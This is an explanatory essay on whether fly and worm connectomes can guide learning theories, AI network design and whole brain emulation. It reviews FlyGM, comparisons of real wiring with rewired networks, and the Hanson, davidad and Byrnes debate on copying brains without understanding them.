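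This argument holds up fairly well in the fly. When Liu shuffled the dopamine connections so that reward and punishment signals went to the wrong places, learning got worse in 88 per cent of the settings in which the real network could learn, and better in none. Shuffling the connections from projection neurons to Kenyon cells made no clear difference in 99 per cent of all the settings tested. A theory of this kind of learning therefore needs separate signals for reward and punishment but can treat the Kenyon cells' inputs as nearly random. Other tasks, such as sorting odours into categories, may depend more on those inputs.

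Huang and colleagues also built a model of how short-term and long-term memories interact, using both the connectome and their recordings to constrain it. Its predictions held up in further experiments. But the researchers could not have worked out from the wiring alone how long each memory lasts.

The wiring was much less useful for identifying the update rule. Asis's two rules use the same connections, but only one allows repeated relearning. Minnick and colleagues' rule weakens a synapse only if the output neuron also fires, although living flies do not require this. When the team removed that condition, the rescaled flies still learned to avoid the odour only when it was paired with punishment. The map does not even show that dopamine weakens these synapses rather than strengthening them.

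It is also unclear what information the Kenyon cells pass on. Lazar and Zhou describe a theory in which similar odours activate similar sets of cells, which lets a fly generalise from one odour to another. In another theory, which they favour, the order in which the cells first fire identifies the odour. Both theories fit the wiring, but if the second is right, a plasticity rule that ignored the order would discard the information that identifies the odour.

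Similar wiring can also serve different functions. According to *Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations*, all the mushroom body's dopamine neurons have similar kinds of connections, but individual neurons differ in how they affect learning, recall and movement. *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity* identifies octopamine, rather than dopamine, as the teaching signal in another circuit, which tracks the direction the fly is facing. A model that applied the mushroom body's learning rule everywhere would therefore get this circuit wrong.

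In the cortex, a connectome could test some parts of each theory while leaving others to experiments on living animals:

| Theory | What a connectome could check | What researchers would still need to record |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate backpropagation | Whether feedback connections reach the neurons that need correcting | Whether the feedback carries errors |
| Predictive learning | Whether an area receives the signals it would need to predict its inputs | Whether synapses change when predictions fail |
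| Energy-based learning | Whether pairs of neurons connect about equally strongly in both directions, as classic versions require | Whether activity settles into combinations that fit together |
| Behavioural-timescale plasticity | Which inputs could trigger the long bursts | How many seconds apart two events can be |

These checks would probably narrow the options less in the cortex than they did in the fly. Fly researchers could interpret the wiring of the mushroom body because they already knew from experiments what dopamine does there. Researchers studying the cortex would often have to identify the teaching signals before they could tell which connections carry them.

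## Would a larger network built on fly wiring become generally intelligent?

Researchers could scale up from the fly by mapping larger brains, ending with a human's, or by using the fly's wiring as the layout of an artificial network, then enlarging that network or training it on harder tasks. Training a network with the fly's wiring requires no new maps, and several groups have tried it. In some experiments the fly's wiring helped the network learn, but in others rewired networks did as well or better. None of the results suggests that a bigger version would become generally intelligent.

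### A controller laid out like a fly's brain

In February 2026, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, described FlyGM, a network that uses the FlyWire map as its layout and moves a simulated fly body. Each neuron holds 32 numbers instead of a voltage. At every step the network updates them like this:

M = WH

new state of neuron v = f(M<sub>v</sub>, η<sub>v</sub>)

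H is a table of every neuron's current numbers and W is the signed matrix of synapse counts, so M<sub>v</sub> is the total input to neuron v. All neurons share f, a small neural network. Each neuron v also has its own list, η<sub>v</sub>, which represents properties that the connectome omits, such as how excitable the neuron is. Training adjusts f and η but not W.

Two more trained components connect this brain to the body. An encoder feeds the sensory neurons 1,253 readings, including joint angles, touch, vision and the path the fly should follow. A decoder turns the states of the output neurons into 59 commands for the body. Because the FlyWire map stops at the neck, the decoder also has to do the work of the nerve cord.

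The team first trained FlyGM to copy a conventional network that could already move the body, then improved it through reinforcement learning. The simulated fly walked, turned and flew steadily, although in flight FlyGM only adjusted a ready-made wingbeat. The team trained several other networks in the same way and measured how far the walking body's angle was off, in degrees:

| Network | Walking straight at 2 cm/s | Turning at 7 radians a second |
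|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring, all connections equal | 4.91 | 11.00 |
| Rewired control, all connections equal | 7.84 | 13.55 |
| Random network | 12.11 | 125.36 |
| Conventional network | 6.76 | 13.90 |

The rewired control had no synapse counts or signs, so the fairest comparison is with the second row. In that comparison, the fly's wiring still has a real advantage on the sharp turn, but it is 2.6 degrees instead of 5.3. FlyGM also learned faster than the other networks during the copying stage.

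The result is weaker evidence about how a fly's brain works. As with the digital sphinx, a trained decoder can make a body walk with the wrong brain, and the rewired control also walked, though less accurately. Jin and colleagues also treat glutamate as excitatory, whereas the models of feeding and walking that best match real flies depend on it being inhibitory. The wiring seems to be a useful starting point for training even though the model probably treats some inhibitory connections as excitatory.

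### When the advantage disappears

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found that a similar advantage came mostly from an unfair comparison. Dhiman trained Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's visual system, rather than FlyGM, to report which way an edge was moving. After five training steps, the network with the real wiring had an error of 0.514 and a random network had 0.698. But both networks had started with values already trained on the real wiring. When both started from the same untrained values, the advantage vanished, and the random network's error was 0.002 lower.

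The real wiring still produced slightly less neural activity, which might save energy. That difference also disappeared when Dhiman used rewired controls that kept each neuron's number of connections the same. Five such controls had an average error of 0.517, compared with 0.516 for the real wiring.

These tests undermine the original claim but do not show that the fly's wiring is useless. Training stopped after five or ten steps, so both networks may have learned little. If the error is averaged over the two coordinates of the direction, as is usual, a network that always output zero would have an error of 0.5. The "rewired" network also kept at least two thirds of the fly's connections, because Dhiman made only 250,000 swaps among about 1.5 million connections, and each swap changes two.

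Longer training does not necessarily remove the bias from borrowed starting values. Liu made a mirror image of the same visual connectome, which can do the task almost as well as the original if its values are set correctly. With values taken from the real wiring, the mirror image did worse than a spatially shuffled network in all 50 versions of the model. This misleading ranking remained when Liu retrained the networks for ten times as long.

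### A fly's wiring learns to add

*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) provides the best evidence that the fly's layout can help with unfamiliar tasks. Its network used the 25.6 million connections of the MaleCNS map without their synapse counts or signs, and training set the strength of every connection from scratch. The rewired control networks kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections but preserved less than 1 per cent of the original pairings.

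One version of the network learned to add whole numbers with totals up to 100. After training on 3,584 sums, it answered 92.8 per cent of new ones correctly, compared with 67.9 per cent for the rewired networks. Another version received signals on a simulated fly's legs and had to match two events to sentences that described them in the right order, using a vocabulary of 100 words. The real wiring scored 61.6 per cent on this task and the rewired networks scored 44.2 per cent, while guessing would score about 17 per cent. In a larger comparison with 20 rewired networks, the real wiring scored 71 per cent and the best rewired network scored 59 per cent.

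So something about which neurons connect to which helped, beyond the number of connections each neuron has. It may be a fairly general property, such as the share of connections that run both ways. In the real wiring, about 30 per cent of connections are matched by one in the opposite direction, compared with about 0.5 per cent in the rewired networks. A random network with more two-way connections might have done just as well, and Cho and colleagues suggest controls that would test this.

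The tasks are also very small. A network with 25.6 million adjustable strengths still got 7 per cent of simple sums wrong, and 21 per cent in the worst of its four training runs. Each task needed a separately trained network, whereas general intelligence would require one system to learn many tasks.

### When rewired networks win

In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) let simulated animals evolve for 600 generations in a world with food, poison and predators. Some started with a compressed version of the fly's brain and others with rewired versions. By the end, the animals with rewired brains were doing better on average.

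Park traced this to a shortcut from the smell receptors to the neurons that command movement. In the compressed fly brain, only 0.012 per cent of the receptors' output goes straight to those neurons. Ordinary rewiring raised this to almost 11 per cent, which let the animals react to smells more directly. When Park added such shortcuts to the fly's wiring, the animals did better in all ten runs. When Park rewired only the interior of the brain and left its sensory and motor connections alone, the average difference from the fly's wiring was negligible.

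The fly's wiring also has to fit inside its body, where long connections take up space and use energy. Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, trained the connectome to tell circles from stars and to judge which of two colours had more dots. The real wiring did better than shuffled versions that kept the lengths of its connections, but worse than freely rewired networks, which had many more long connections. On the shape task, it scored 64 per cent and the freely rewired networks scored 70 per cent.

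The freer networks still performed better after the team removed connections until the total connection length matched the fly's. A software network does not need to keep most connections short, so a layout that is efficient for a fly may be a disadvantage in software.

### Making the network bigger

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Biological Processing Units*, enlarged a fly connectome. They began with the roughly 3,000 neurons of a larva's brain, kept the connections fixed, and trained only the layers that carry information in and out. The network scored 58 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard test of sorting small colour photographs into ten categories. Its accuracy rose steadily as they expanded it up to fivefold, and remained higher than that of a conventional network with a fixed random middle layer.

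A statistical model generated the added neurons to match the average connections among three broad groups (sensory, output and everything else). The larger network is therefore a larva's brain surrounded by mostly random circuitry, and Yu and colleagues did not compare it with an enlarged rewired connectome. Its improvement may show only that larger random networks give the trained output layer more signals to combine.

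A looser approach borrows features of the fly's circuits instead of copying its wiring. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an image network with feedback loops and, as in the fly's eye, separate channels for brightening and darkening. Its accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object, rose from 60.8 to 66.3 per cent when the number of trained values doubled to 3.7 million. A later version reached 66.5 per cent.

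ResNet18, a conventional design from 2015, scored 69.3 per cent with 11.7 million trained values, but needed only about a quarter as many calculations per image as the fly-inspired network. ResNet18 also scored 83 per cent on CIFAR-10 when Li and colleagues trained it from scratch. The fly-inspired network is compact, but it improves with size as conventional networks do, and these results don't suggest that it would overtake them. In *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026), however, a robot-navigation network derived from fly wiring needed about three to five times fewer calculations per step than two conventional networks.

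Most of these networks learned through gradient-based training, the standard method of machine learning, rather than through a fly's plasticity rules. If a much larger version did become generally intelligent, that would be due in good part to the training method and the data.

### A useful algorithm from a fly circuit

Computer scientists can use ideas from fly circuits without copying or enlarging the circuits. In *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* (2017), Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha based a method for finding similar items in a large collection on the fly's sense of smell. Search software often does this by hashing, which gives each item a short tag so that similar items get similar tags. The usual method compresses the data, whereas the fly spreads signals from about 50 types of odour receptor across about 2,000 Kenyon cells, then silences all but the most active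 5 per cent.

A toy version has four features and six cells. Each cell adds up a different pair of features, and the two cells with the highest totals form the tag.

| Item | Features | Totals in cells 1 to 6 | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1, 2, 0 | 6, 7, 5, 3, 1, 2 | cells 1 and 2 |
| B, similar to A | 4, 1, 3, 0 | 5, 7, 4, 4, 1, 3 | cells 1 and 2 |
| C, different | 0, 5, 1, 3 | 5, 1, 3, 6, 8, 4 | cells 4 and 5 |

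To find items like A, the software looks for others with the same tag, so it finds B without comparing every feature. On standard collections of images and words, the fly's method found similar items more accurately than the usual method with tags of the same length. The method did not need the fly's exact connections, because each cell can sample its inputs at random. The researchers published it seven years before the first map of a whole adult fly brain.

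### Why a fly's wiring is mostly innate

A fly does not have to learn to walk or fly. The larval connectome came from an animal only a few hours old, which had had little time to learn, and strong connections in the adult brain are largely the same from one fly to the next. Most of the layout must therefore come from the genome and development. A network that copies this layout starts with wiring that evolved to suit a fly's body and way of life.

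Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour is innate in this way. But a genome is too small to list every connection in a large brain, so it has to contain compact rules for building one. Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck".

We can compare the size of a genome with the size of a list of a brain's synapses by measuring both in bits. DNA has four letters, so each letter holds two bits. To list the synapses, we go through the sending neurons in order and name the receiving neuron at each synapse. Naming one of N neurons takes log<sub>2</sub> N bits, which is about 17 for a fly and 36 for a human.

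| | Fruit fly | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in the genome | 1.8 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Bits in the genome | about 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> | about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Synapses | 5.45 × 10<sup>7</sup> | roughly 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Bits to list every synapse | about 10<sup>9</sup> | about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| List compared with genome | 2.5 times as large | a million times as large |

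The human synapse count is only a rough estimate, but the gap between the wiring list and the genome would remain enormous even if the count were wrong by a factor of ten. In a fly, the two are close enough in size that the method of counting matters. If we list only the 2.7 million connections of five or more synapses, and name each receiving neuron once, the list shrinks to about 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> bits and would fit in the genome eight times over.

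These are uncompressed counts, so they do not establish how much of either brain is innate. A short rule can produce a lot of wiring, as when development repeats nearly the same column hundreds of times across the fly's visual system. Much of the genome is also unrelated to the brain. Some wiring that the genome does not specify may be random rather than learned, like many of the inputs to Kenyon cells.

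The comparison makes it very unlikely that a human genome specifies each synapse. This, and how much people learn after birth, suggest that a larger copy of the fly's layout would lack much of what makes human intelligence general. Zador still argued that innate wiring is what lets animals learn so quickly, and that AI researchers should look for the rules that produce it.

### What flies may share with larger brains

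The strongest argument for fly wiring is that flies do more than react by reflex. They form memories in the mushroom body and keep track of their heading as they move. In Liu's model of the fly's internal compass, activity kept marking a direction only when the connections were arranged as they are in the real fly. Liu also tuned models with other arrangements, but no tuning produced the same result. Mammals also have neurons that track heading, so the fly's compass might reveal a principle that applies beyond flies.

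Walking is another example. Sherrington based his idea about opposing muscles on studies of mammals, and Guan and colleagues found the arrangement he described throughout the fly's leg circuits, even at joints that stayed inactive in their simulations.

Similar behaviour is weaker evidence of a shared principle. Correig-Fraga and colleagues' network distinguished numbers more accurately when the ratio between them was larger, as people and real flies do, but the shuffled networks did too.

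If flies and people share principles, researchers could build those principles into networks of any size, as Dasgupta and colleagues did with hashing. The case for enlarging the fly's own layout would also require that layout to keep or extend its lead over well-matched rewired networks as the networks got larger and the tasks harder. None of these experiments has tested that.

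## Can a brain be copied without being understood?

Borrowing a principle from a fly circuit requires working out what the circuit does. Copying a brain is supposed to make this unnecessary. The worm *C. elegans* is the natural test of that idea. Researchers mapped its 302 neurons in 1986, but nobody has yet emulated it, and researchers disagree about why.

### The case for yes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote *The Age of Em* (2016) about a future economy run by "ems", or emulated human brains. In an interview with John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compares making an em to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer could watch the program, guess how it works and write a new version, or could write an emulator for the old machine and run the program unchanged. Writing the emulator requires knowing how the old machine carries out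 instructions, but not how the program works.

A brain's cells correspond to the old machine. Hanson thinks an em would need cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each kind of brain cell processes signals. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the scientific work into scanning, which reads the state of a particular brain, and "functionalization", which means learning the rules by which neurons compute and change. Hanson claims that functionalization can stop at the level of the cell.

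Hanson's main argument is that evolution shaped the brain to process signals robustly, so the physical quantities that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from everything else going on in a cell. He points out that this is true of ears and eyes, and that engineers have built working artificial versions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes this argument and disagrees with it in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023).

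Cochlear implants are weaker evidence than they seem that a brain can be copied without being understood. Their designers used reverse engineering. They knew that the inner ear splits sound into frequencies, and they built a device that does the same job in a different way. The implant also sends its signals to a living brain, which can learn to interpret them even when they are poor.

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, turned the idea into a proposed research programme. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written discussion between davidad, Anders Sandberg and two others, includes an argument about what a scan can ignore:

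1. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster.
2. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only about as far as the gap at a synapse.
3. Everything else that matters to fast thought must therefore be electrical.
4. Electrical signals need a difference in voltage, which in brain tissue exists only across a membrane.
5. Thinking therefore depends on membranes and synapses, and a scan can leave out most of what is inside the cell.

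Even so, davidad thinks a connectome is not enough. Proteins in the membrane turn neurotransmitters into electrical signals and shape each spike, and davidad suspects that at least dozens of kinds behave differently enough to matter. A scan would have to measure the density of each kind across every neuron. The proposal is to swell the tissue to 11 times its original size in each direction, label the proteins with fluorescent "barcodes", and image them with light microscopes.

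To find out what the densities do, davidad would start with organoids, tiny clusters of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers would record the activity of a living organoid's neurons, then slice and scan the organoid, and train a model to predict the recorded activity from the scan. If the model worked on organoids it wasn't trained on, they could try it on a scan of a whole brain, all without needing to know what any circuit is for.

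The argument from speed applies only to fast thought, however. Learning takes minutes to days, which is long enough for chemistry inside the cell to play a part. davidad accepts that uploads made by any known process would probably be unable to learn or form memories. In the discussion that followed, one participant suggested that a mathematician copied just before an exam might still do well. Byrnes replied that such a copy would be of little use if it could not master a new field in the months afterwards. davidad has stopped pursuing uploading, partly because of doubts that it would be enough to protect the world from dangerous AI.

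### Byrnes's case for no

Byrnes agrees with Hanson and davidad that the first step is to map a human connectome and collect as much other data as possible, but they disagree about what to do with the data. Byrnes illustrates this by imagining the finished program. Without reverse engineering, it would be a vast list of neurons and their connections, with entries such as the properties of neuron 782384364 and the type of synapse that connects it to neuron 935783951. With reverse engineering, it would look like ordinary machine-learning code, with readable algorithms and variables named "value function" or "prediction error". Only the learned values, which hold a particular person's knowledge and memories, would be an unreadable mass of numbers taken from the scan.

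Byrnes doubts that the first kind of program will ever work, and gives eight examples of what it would have to get right. One is the release of milk. When a baby mammal suckles, neurons in its mother's hypothalamus fire together in a burst every few minutes, releasing a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood. The physiologist Gareth Leng and others spent decades finding out how these cells synchronise, since neither synapses nor electrical junctions link them. In their 2008 model, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and these chemicals spread through the tissue to neighbouring cells.

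A program that releases a pulse every few minutes during suckling is easy to write. Reproducing the pulses from the properties of individual cells was much harder, even though the researchers knew which behaviour to look for and had unusually easy access to the cells. A team copying a whole brain would have to do the same for many circuits whose behaviour it did not know in advance.

Another example is taste aversion. An animal that eats something new and feels sick hours later may avoid that food afterwards. Byrnes cites Adaikkan and Rosenblum, who found two molecular changes that begin in neurons of the insular cortex 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One lasts until about three hours after the taste and the other until about eight, so the neurons may still carry a trace of the meal when the sickness starts. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last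 few seconds would be unable to make sense of the data. An upload could manage without taste aversion, but Byrnes suspects that similar mechanisms affect ordinary thinking, for instance by making an idea easier to recall if it came up three hours ago. That is a guess, and much of the case against copying depends on whether it is right.

The third example is receptors, the proteins that detect neurotransmitters. Some are channels that open at once and let charged particles into the cell, which is easy to model. Others, called metabotropic receptors, start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. Depending on the cell, these reactions can change which genes are active, how many neuropeptides the cell makes, or even its plasticity rules. The effects can last for almost any length of time. To model such a neuron from the bottom up, researchers would have to work out these reactions by experiment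 for each type of cell.

Copying a brain without understanding it saves work only if the brain has far fewer kinds of components than kinds of circuits. Byrnes thinks the two numbers may be similar. The human genome has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so Byrnes estimates that the brain can have no more than hundreds or a few thousand functional parts to understand. But the genome also limits the variety of components, so this argument doesn't show that understanding would be less work than copying. The estimate does make understanding a whole brain look more manageable than one might expect from its billions of neurons.

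### When a simulation fails

Byrnes also argues that when a simulation fails, its builders may have no idea what is missing. The invented sugar circuit, in which neurons fire at 8 units, shows why. Suppose that a team wrongly estimates the inhibitory neuron N's synapses at half their true strength, so that the simulated motor neuron M receives 12.5 units and keeps firing while the sugar stays, when the real one stops. At least three repairs would make the simulation match the animal:

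| Repair | Sugar stays | Sugar stays, and another neuron adds 2 units | No sugar, and another neuron sends 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the strength of N's synapses | 5 units: M stops | 7 units: M stops | M fires |
| Raise M's threshold to 14 | 12.5 units: M stops | 14.5 units: M fires | M stays silent |
| Add a chemical that weakens the sugar cell's synapses onto M by a quarter | 7.5 units: M stops | 9.5 units: M fires | M fires |

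All three repairs fix the original error, but they predict different behaviour in other situations. A real brain would have far more than three candidates. One participant in the discussion of davidad's plan worried that a team could fall into "endless parameter-fiddling", in which a very good fit hides a bad model.

More experiments can narrow the options, as the last two columns suggest. Recordings from inside a circuit also help locate a fault. Minnick and colleagues traced their simulated fly's poor sense of smell to a few neurons in the antennal lobe without a complete theory of the fly's brain. But they noticed the problem because earlier researchers had measured how many Kenyon cells a normal odour activates. For much of the human brain, nobody knows what normal activity looks like in that much detail.

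Sandberg suggested practising on an artificial network whose computation is already known. A team would convert the network into realistic model neurons, place these in simulated brain tissue, simulate the scan, and then try to recover the original computation. This would expose mistakes in the scanning and reconstruction, but it could not reveal a biological mechanism the team had left out.

### A worm with 302 neurons

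If wiring and cell models were enough to copy a brain, the worm's should have been copied first, because its connectome is nearly 40 years older than the whole fly brain's. By 2004, a team at Hiroshima University had a virtual worm that responded to pokes on its head, according to *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, a 2025 essay in Asterisk by a researcher who is building a worm simulation. The team did not know the neurons' electrical properties, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right response.

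OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, had the larger goal of understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, *OpenWorm*, 2014). By 2018 the project had combined a simulated body in fluid with a model of the nervous system (*OpenWorm: overview and recent advances*, 2018). But its February 2026 design document, *DD002*, still sets a target of crawling that matches recordings of real worms to within 15 per cent. At MIT, davidad tried a different method, using light to switch neurons on and off in living worms. In 2011 davidad wrote that it would be extremely surprising if the problem were still open in 2020, but abandoned this work a year later.

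*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of how well the worm's wiring predicts its activity. The researchers used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of those possible in the head. Under a strict statistical test, 1,310 pairs showed a reliable response, whether the signal travelled directly or through other neurons.

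The researchers compared these responses with a model based on the connectome. Pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more. But its predictions of the size of each response were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair (R² was below zero, where 1 would be perfect). When the researchers adjusted the strength and sign of each known connection to fit the data, the match improved but remained poor.

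Part of the reason is that worm neurons also signal without synapses. Activating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that it isn't directly connected to. These responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that cannot release certain chemicals outside synapses. The wiring also predicted activity somewhat better in the mutants than in normal worms. Some of these signals took less than a second, which is a problem for davidad's argument that chemicals spread too slowly to matter in fast thought. However, a worm's head is tiny, and Randi and colleagues note that such signals may be slower or weaker in a larger brain.

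These chemicals can also be essential to behaviour. Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns* reports an MIT study of worms following smells. Without tyramine, a chemical similar to noradrenaline, the worms got stuck moving backwards or failed to make the turn they had planned.

Hanson could also take some encouragement from Randi and colleagues. They predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better from their measured signals than from the wiring, without needing to know what any of the neurons were for. However, the worms were immobilised and less active than normal, and the experiment activated only one neuron at a time, so it could not show how signals combine. The wiring may also be more informative than the first comparison suggested. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model that is constrained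 by the connectome and takes its remaining values from recordings of worms whose neurons researchers had activated with light.

Recent models reproduce more of the worm's behaviour. BAAIWorm, released in December 2024, divides each neuron into several compartments and simulates a body with 96 muscles in fluid. The simulated worm crawls towards food by sensing its concentration. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* says that the model simulates the entire nervous system but has simplified senses. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a complete digital twin of the nervous system.

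Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, modelled how worms switch between crawling forwards and backwards. They calculated the activity x of 15 neurons with this equation:

τ dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = f<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) + β Σ W<sub>ij</sub>(x<sub>j</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>) + Σ A<sub>ij</sub> σ(x<sub>j</sub>)

The constant τ sets how fast activity changes. The first term on the right is the neuron's own tendency to settle at either a low or a high level of activity. The second is the effect of gap junctions, which pull neuron i towards the activity of its neighbours. The third is the effect of synapses, where the function σ is zero for any sending neuron whose activity is below zero. The connectome supplies the gap-junction strengths W and shows which synaptic weights A must be zero. Morrison and Young estimated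 the remaining weights, including whether each one excites or inhibits, from 22 recordings of living worms.

The model switches direction in much the same irregular way as a worm. But it cannot run by itself, because it needs the activity of another 112 neurons, which Morrison and Young supplied from recordings. They also left out PVC and DVA, two neurons known to matter for movement, because the recordings didn't include them. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that an emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, connections that change with experience, hormones, and some non-neuronal cells. It finds that no existing model of any animal has all of these.

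### Was it only a lack of tools?

Supporters of emulation reply that research on the worm has lacked effort and data, so its slow progress is weak evidence about what is possible. Asterisk points out that researchers long had to attach electrodes to measure a neuron's electrical properties, and could measure only about three neurons at once. Sensitive fluorescent proteins and fast microscopes that can show the activity of a worm's whole brain became available only between about 2013 and 2015. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years.

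This explains the failures before 2015 well. Byrnes also admits to not knowing the worm research in detail, and davidad, who does, was still hopeful about human uploads in 2023. But better tools have existed for a decade, and research with them has shown that the problem is more complicated than the connectome suggested. The essay in Asterisk proposes recording thousands of worms and using machine learning to derive equations for every neuron and connection. If that produced a simulated worm that behaved correctly in new situations and learned from experience, it would be strong evidence for Hanson's view. Continued failure with that much data would be much better evidence for Byrnes's view than the failures so far.

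### Training a network to imitate a brain

A third option is to skip both the cell models and the theory. In a comment on Byrnes's post, a member of a "Lo-Fi Uploading" group at a brain emulation workshop proposed raising a mouse in a laboratory full of cameras and sensors, then training an artificial neural network to control a simulated mouse body the way the real mouse controls its own. Recordings of the brain's inputs and outputs would contain indirect information about the computation in between, and with enough data, training might recover much of it. A second network could then learn to predict the first one's values from a brain scan.

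Researchers have already built models that imitate parts of this process. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a worm model trained on recordings. It predicts the worm's movements from its neural activity, and its neural activity from its shape. Each experiment recorded only some of the neurons, so the researchers assumed that, once the worm's behaviour is known, each neuron's activity is independent of the others'. This assumption may be good enough for predicting movement, but it leaves out the interactions between neurons that an emulation has to reproduce.

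For the human brain, d'Ascoli and colleagues built TRIBE v2, which predicts what a brain scanner would record when a person watches a video, hears a sound or follows speech. According to *EurekaBench* (2026), a test of AI systems' ability to make scientific discoveries, the model predicts activity at 20,484 places on the surface of the cortex. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, so each place represents nearly 800,000 of them on average. Such a model would represent many different patterns of firing identically. TRIBE v2 also predicts a brain's response to a film but cannot do what the viewer could do next, such as discuss it.

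Imitation can miss anything that the recordings don't contain. If each recording lasts an hour, for example, no network could learn from them that an animal comes to avoid a new food if it gets sick five hours after eating it. Recordings may also leave out rare situations. Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another participant in the discussion of davidad's plan, worried that training might produce a system that has human-like inputs and outputs but works differently inside and behaves unpredictably in new situations. davidad thought that training on neural activity would be slightly better than training on words, because neural activity gives more information about the processes that produce the words, but that it would not remove this risk.

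The method also depends on data that researchers cannot yet collect. Carboncopies says high-resolution recording of living brains remains difficult. Even a good imitation might be a simulation rather than an emulation, and its builders would have to silence parts of the network to tell which it was.

### Would a copy have a mind?

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues that emulation is much less promising than it looks. Its supposed advantage over other routes to human-level AI is that researchers can copy the brain's wiring without understanding the mind. But Mandelbaum points out that the wiring diagram omits hormones and neuromodulators such as serotonin. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, probably without changing a single connection. Calm and excitement are psychological states, so a copy of the wiring alone would leave out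 part of the person's psychology.

Mandelbaum thinks this leaves supporters of emulation with two choices. They can accept that the mind depends on processes smaller than neurons, perhaps much smaller, in which case emulation would need far more data and knowledge and would lose its advantage. Or they can accept a biological theory of consciousness, according to which only the right kind of living tissue can have experiences, so software could never be conscious, however detailed.

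Ned Block, the philosopher most associated with the biological theory, supports it with an experiment in which people briefly see 12 letters in three rows. When asked to report all the letters, they can name only three or four, but they can name that many from any single row the experimenter picks afterwards. Block concludes that they consciously saw all 12, and that consciousness is therefore more than having information available for use. Mandelbaum claims only that researchers have not ruled out the biological theory.

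An upload's lack of consciousness might matter even to someone who only wants it to be intelligent. Mandelbaum suggests that wanting something may partly consist of feeling a certain way. An upload without feelings might have no desires, and so no reason to work on a problem or even to think.

Computationalists, who hold that mental processes are computations, can reply that chemicals affect the mind by changing what neurons do, and a computer can calculate those changes. In the sugar circuit, a hunger hormone might lower M's threshold from 8 to 4. M would then keep firing on the 5 units it receives while the sugar remains, so a hungry animal would keep its mouthparts out. Once researchers know this effect, they need to add only one number to the model. Sandberg and Bostrom's list of possible levels of detail includes the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Two of the three leading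 theories of consciousness that Mandelbaum discusses define consciousness by what a mental state does, which would allow software to be conscious.

This reply also answers much of the argument about desire. An accurate emulation would include the processes that make a person get up and start work, so it would behave as if motivated whether or not it felt anything. A copy without those processes would lack motivation, but it would also fail as an emulation. Mandelbaum's argument is therefore convincing against the idea that a connectome is enough, but not against emulation in general. It does show that the more chemistry a copy needs, the weaker the claim that copying is the easy route.

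### Would brain-like AI come first?

Byrnes argues that if copying a brain requires understanding it, someone might use that understanding to build AI before anyone finishes a copy. He draws on Randal Koene, the neuroscientist behind Carboncopies, who holds that emulation requires understanding the brain first. If researchers worked out how the cortex learns, they could write the algorithm as ordinary code, start it with random values and train it, much as engineers train AI now, without scanning anyone's brain.

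An emulation would take more work than brain-like AI. Its builders would need a scan that included all the relevant data, and they might discover only at this point that their scans had missed something. They would have to translate a person's memories from neurons into a form that suits computer chips, possibly with losses, and connect the copy to a body similar enough to the one it had learned to control. The builders of brain-like AI could avoid most of this, and could use an artificial substitute for any part of the brain they did not understand. Byrnes therefore expects that even if emulations came first, brain-like AI would follow within a couple of years.

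Byrnes would prefer to be wrong, because a working copy that nobody understood would be hard to modify. People could run it without being able to turn it into something more powerful and dangerous. A copy made through reverse engineering would come with readable algorithms, so someone could give it a much larger cortex or replace its human drives with a desire to raise a company's share price.

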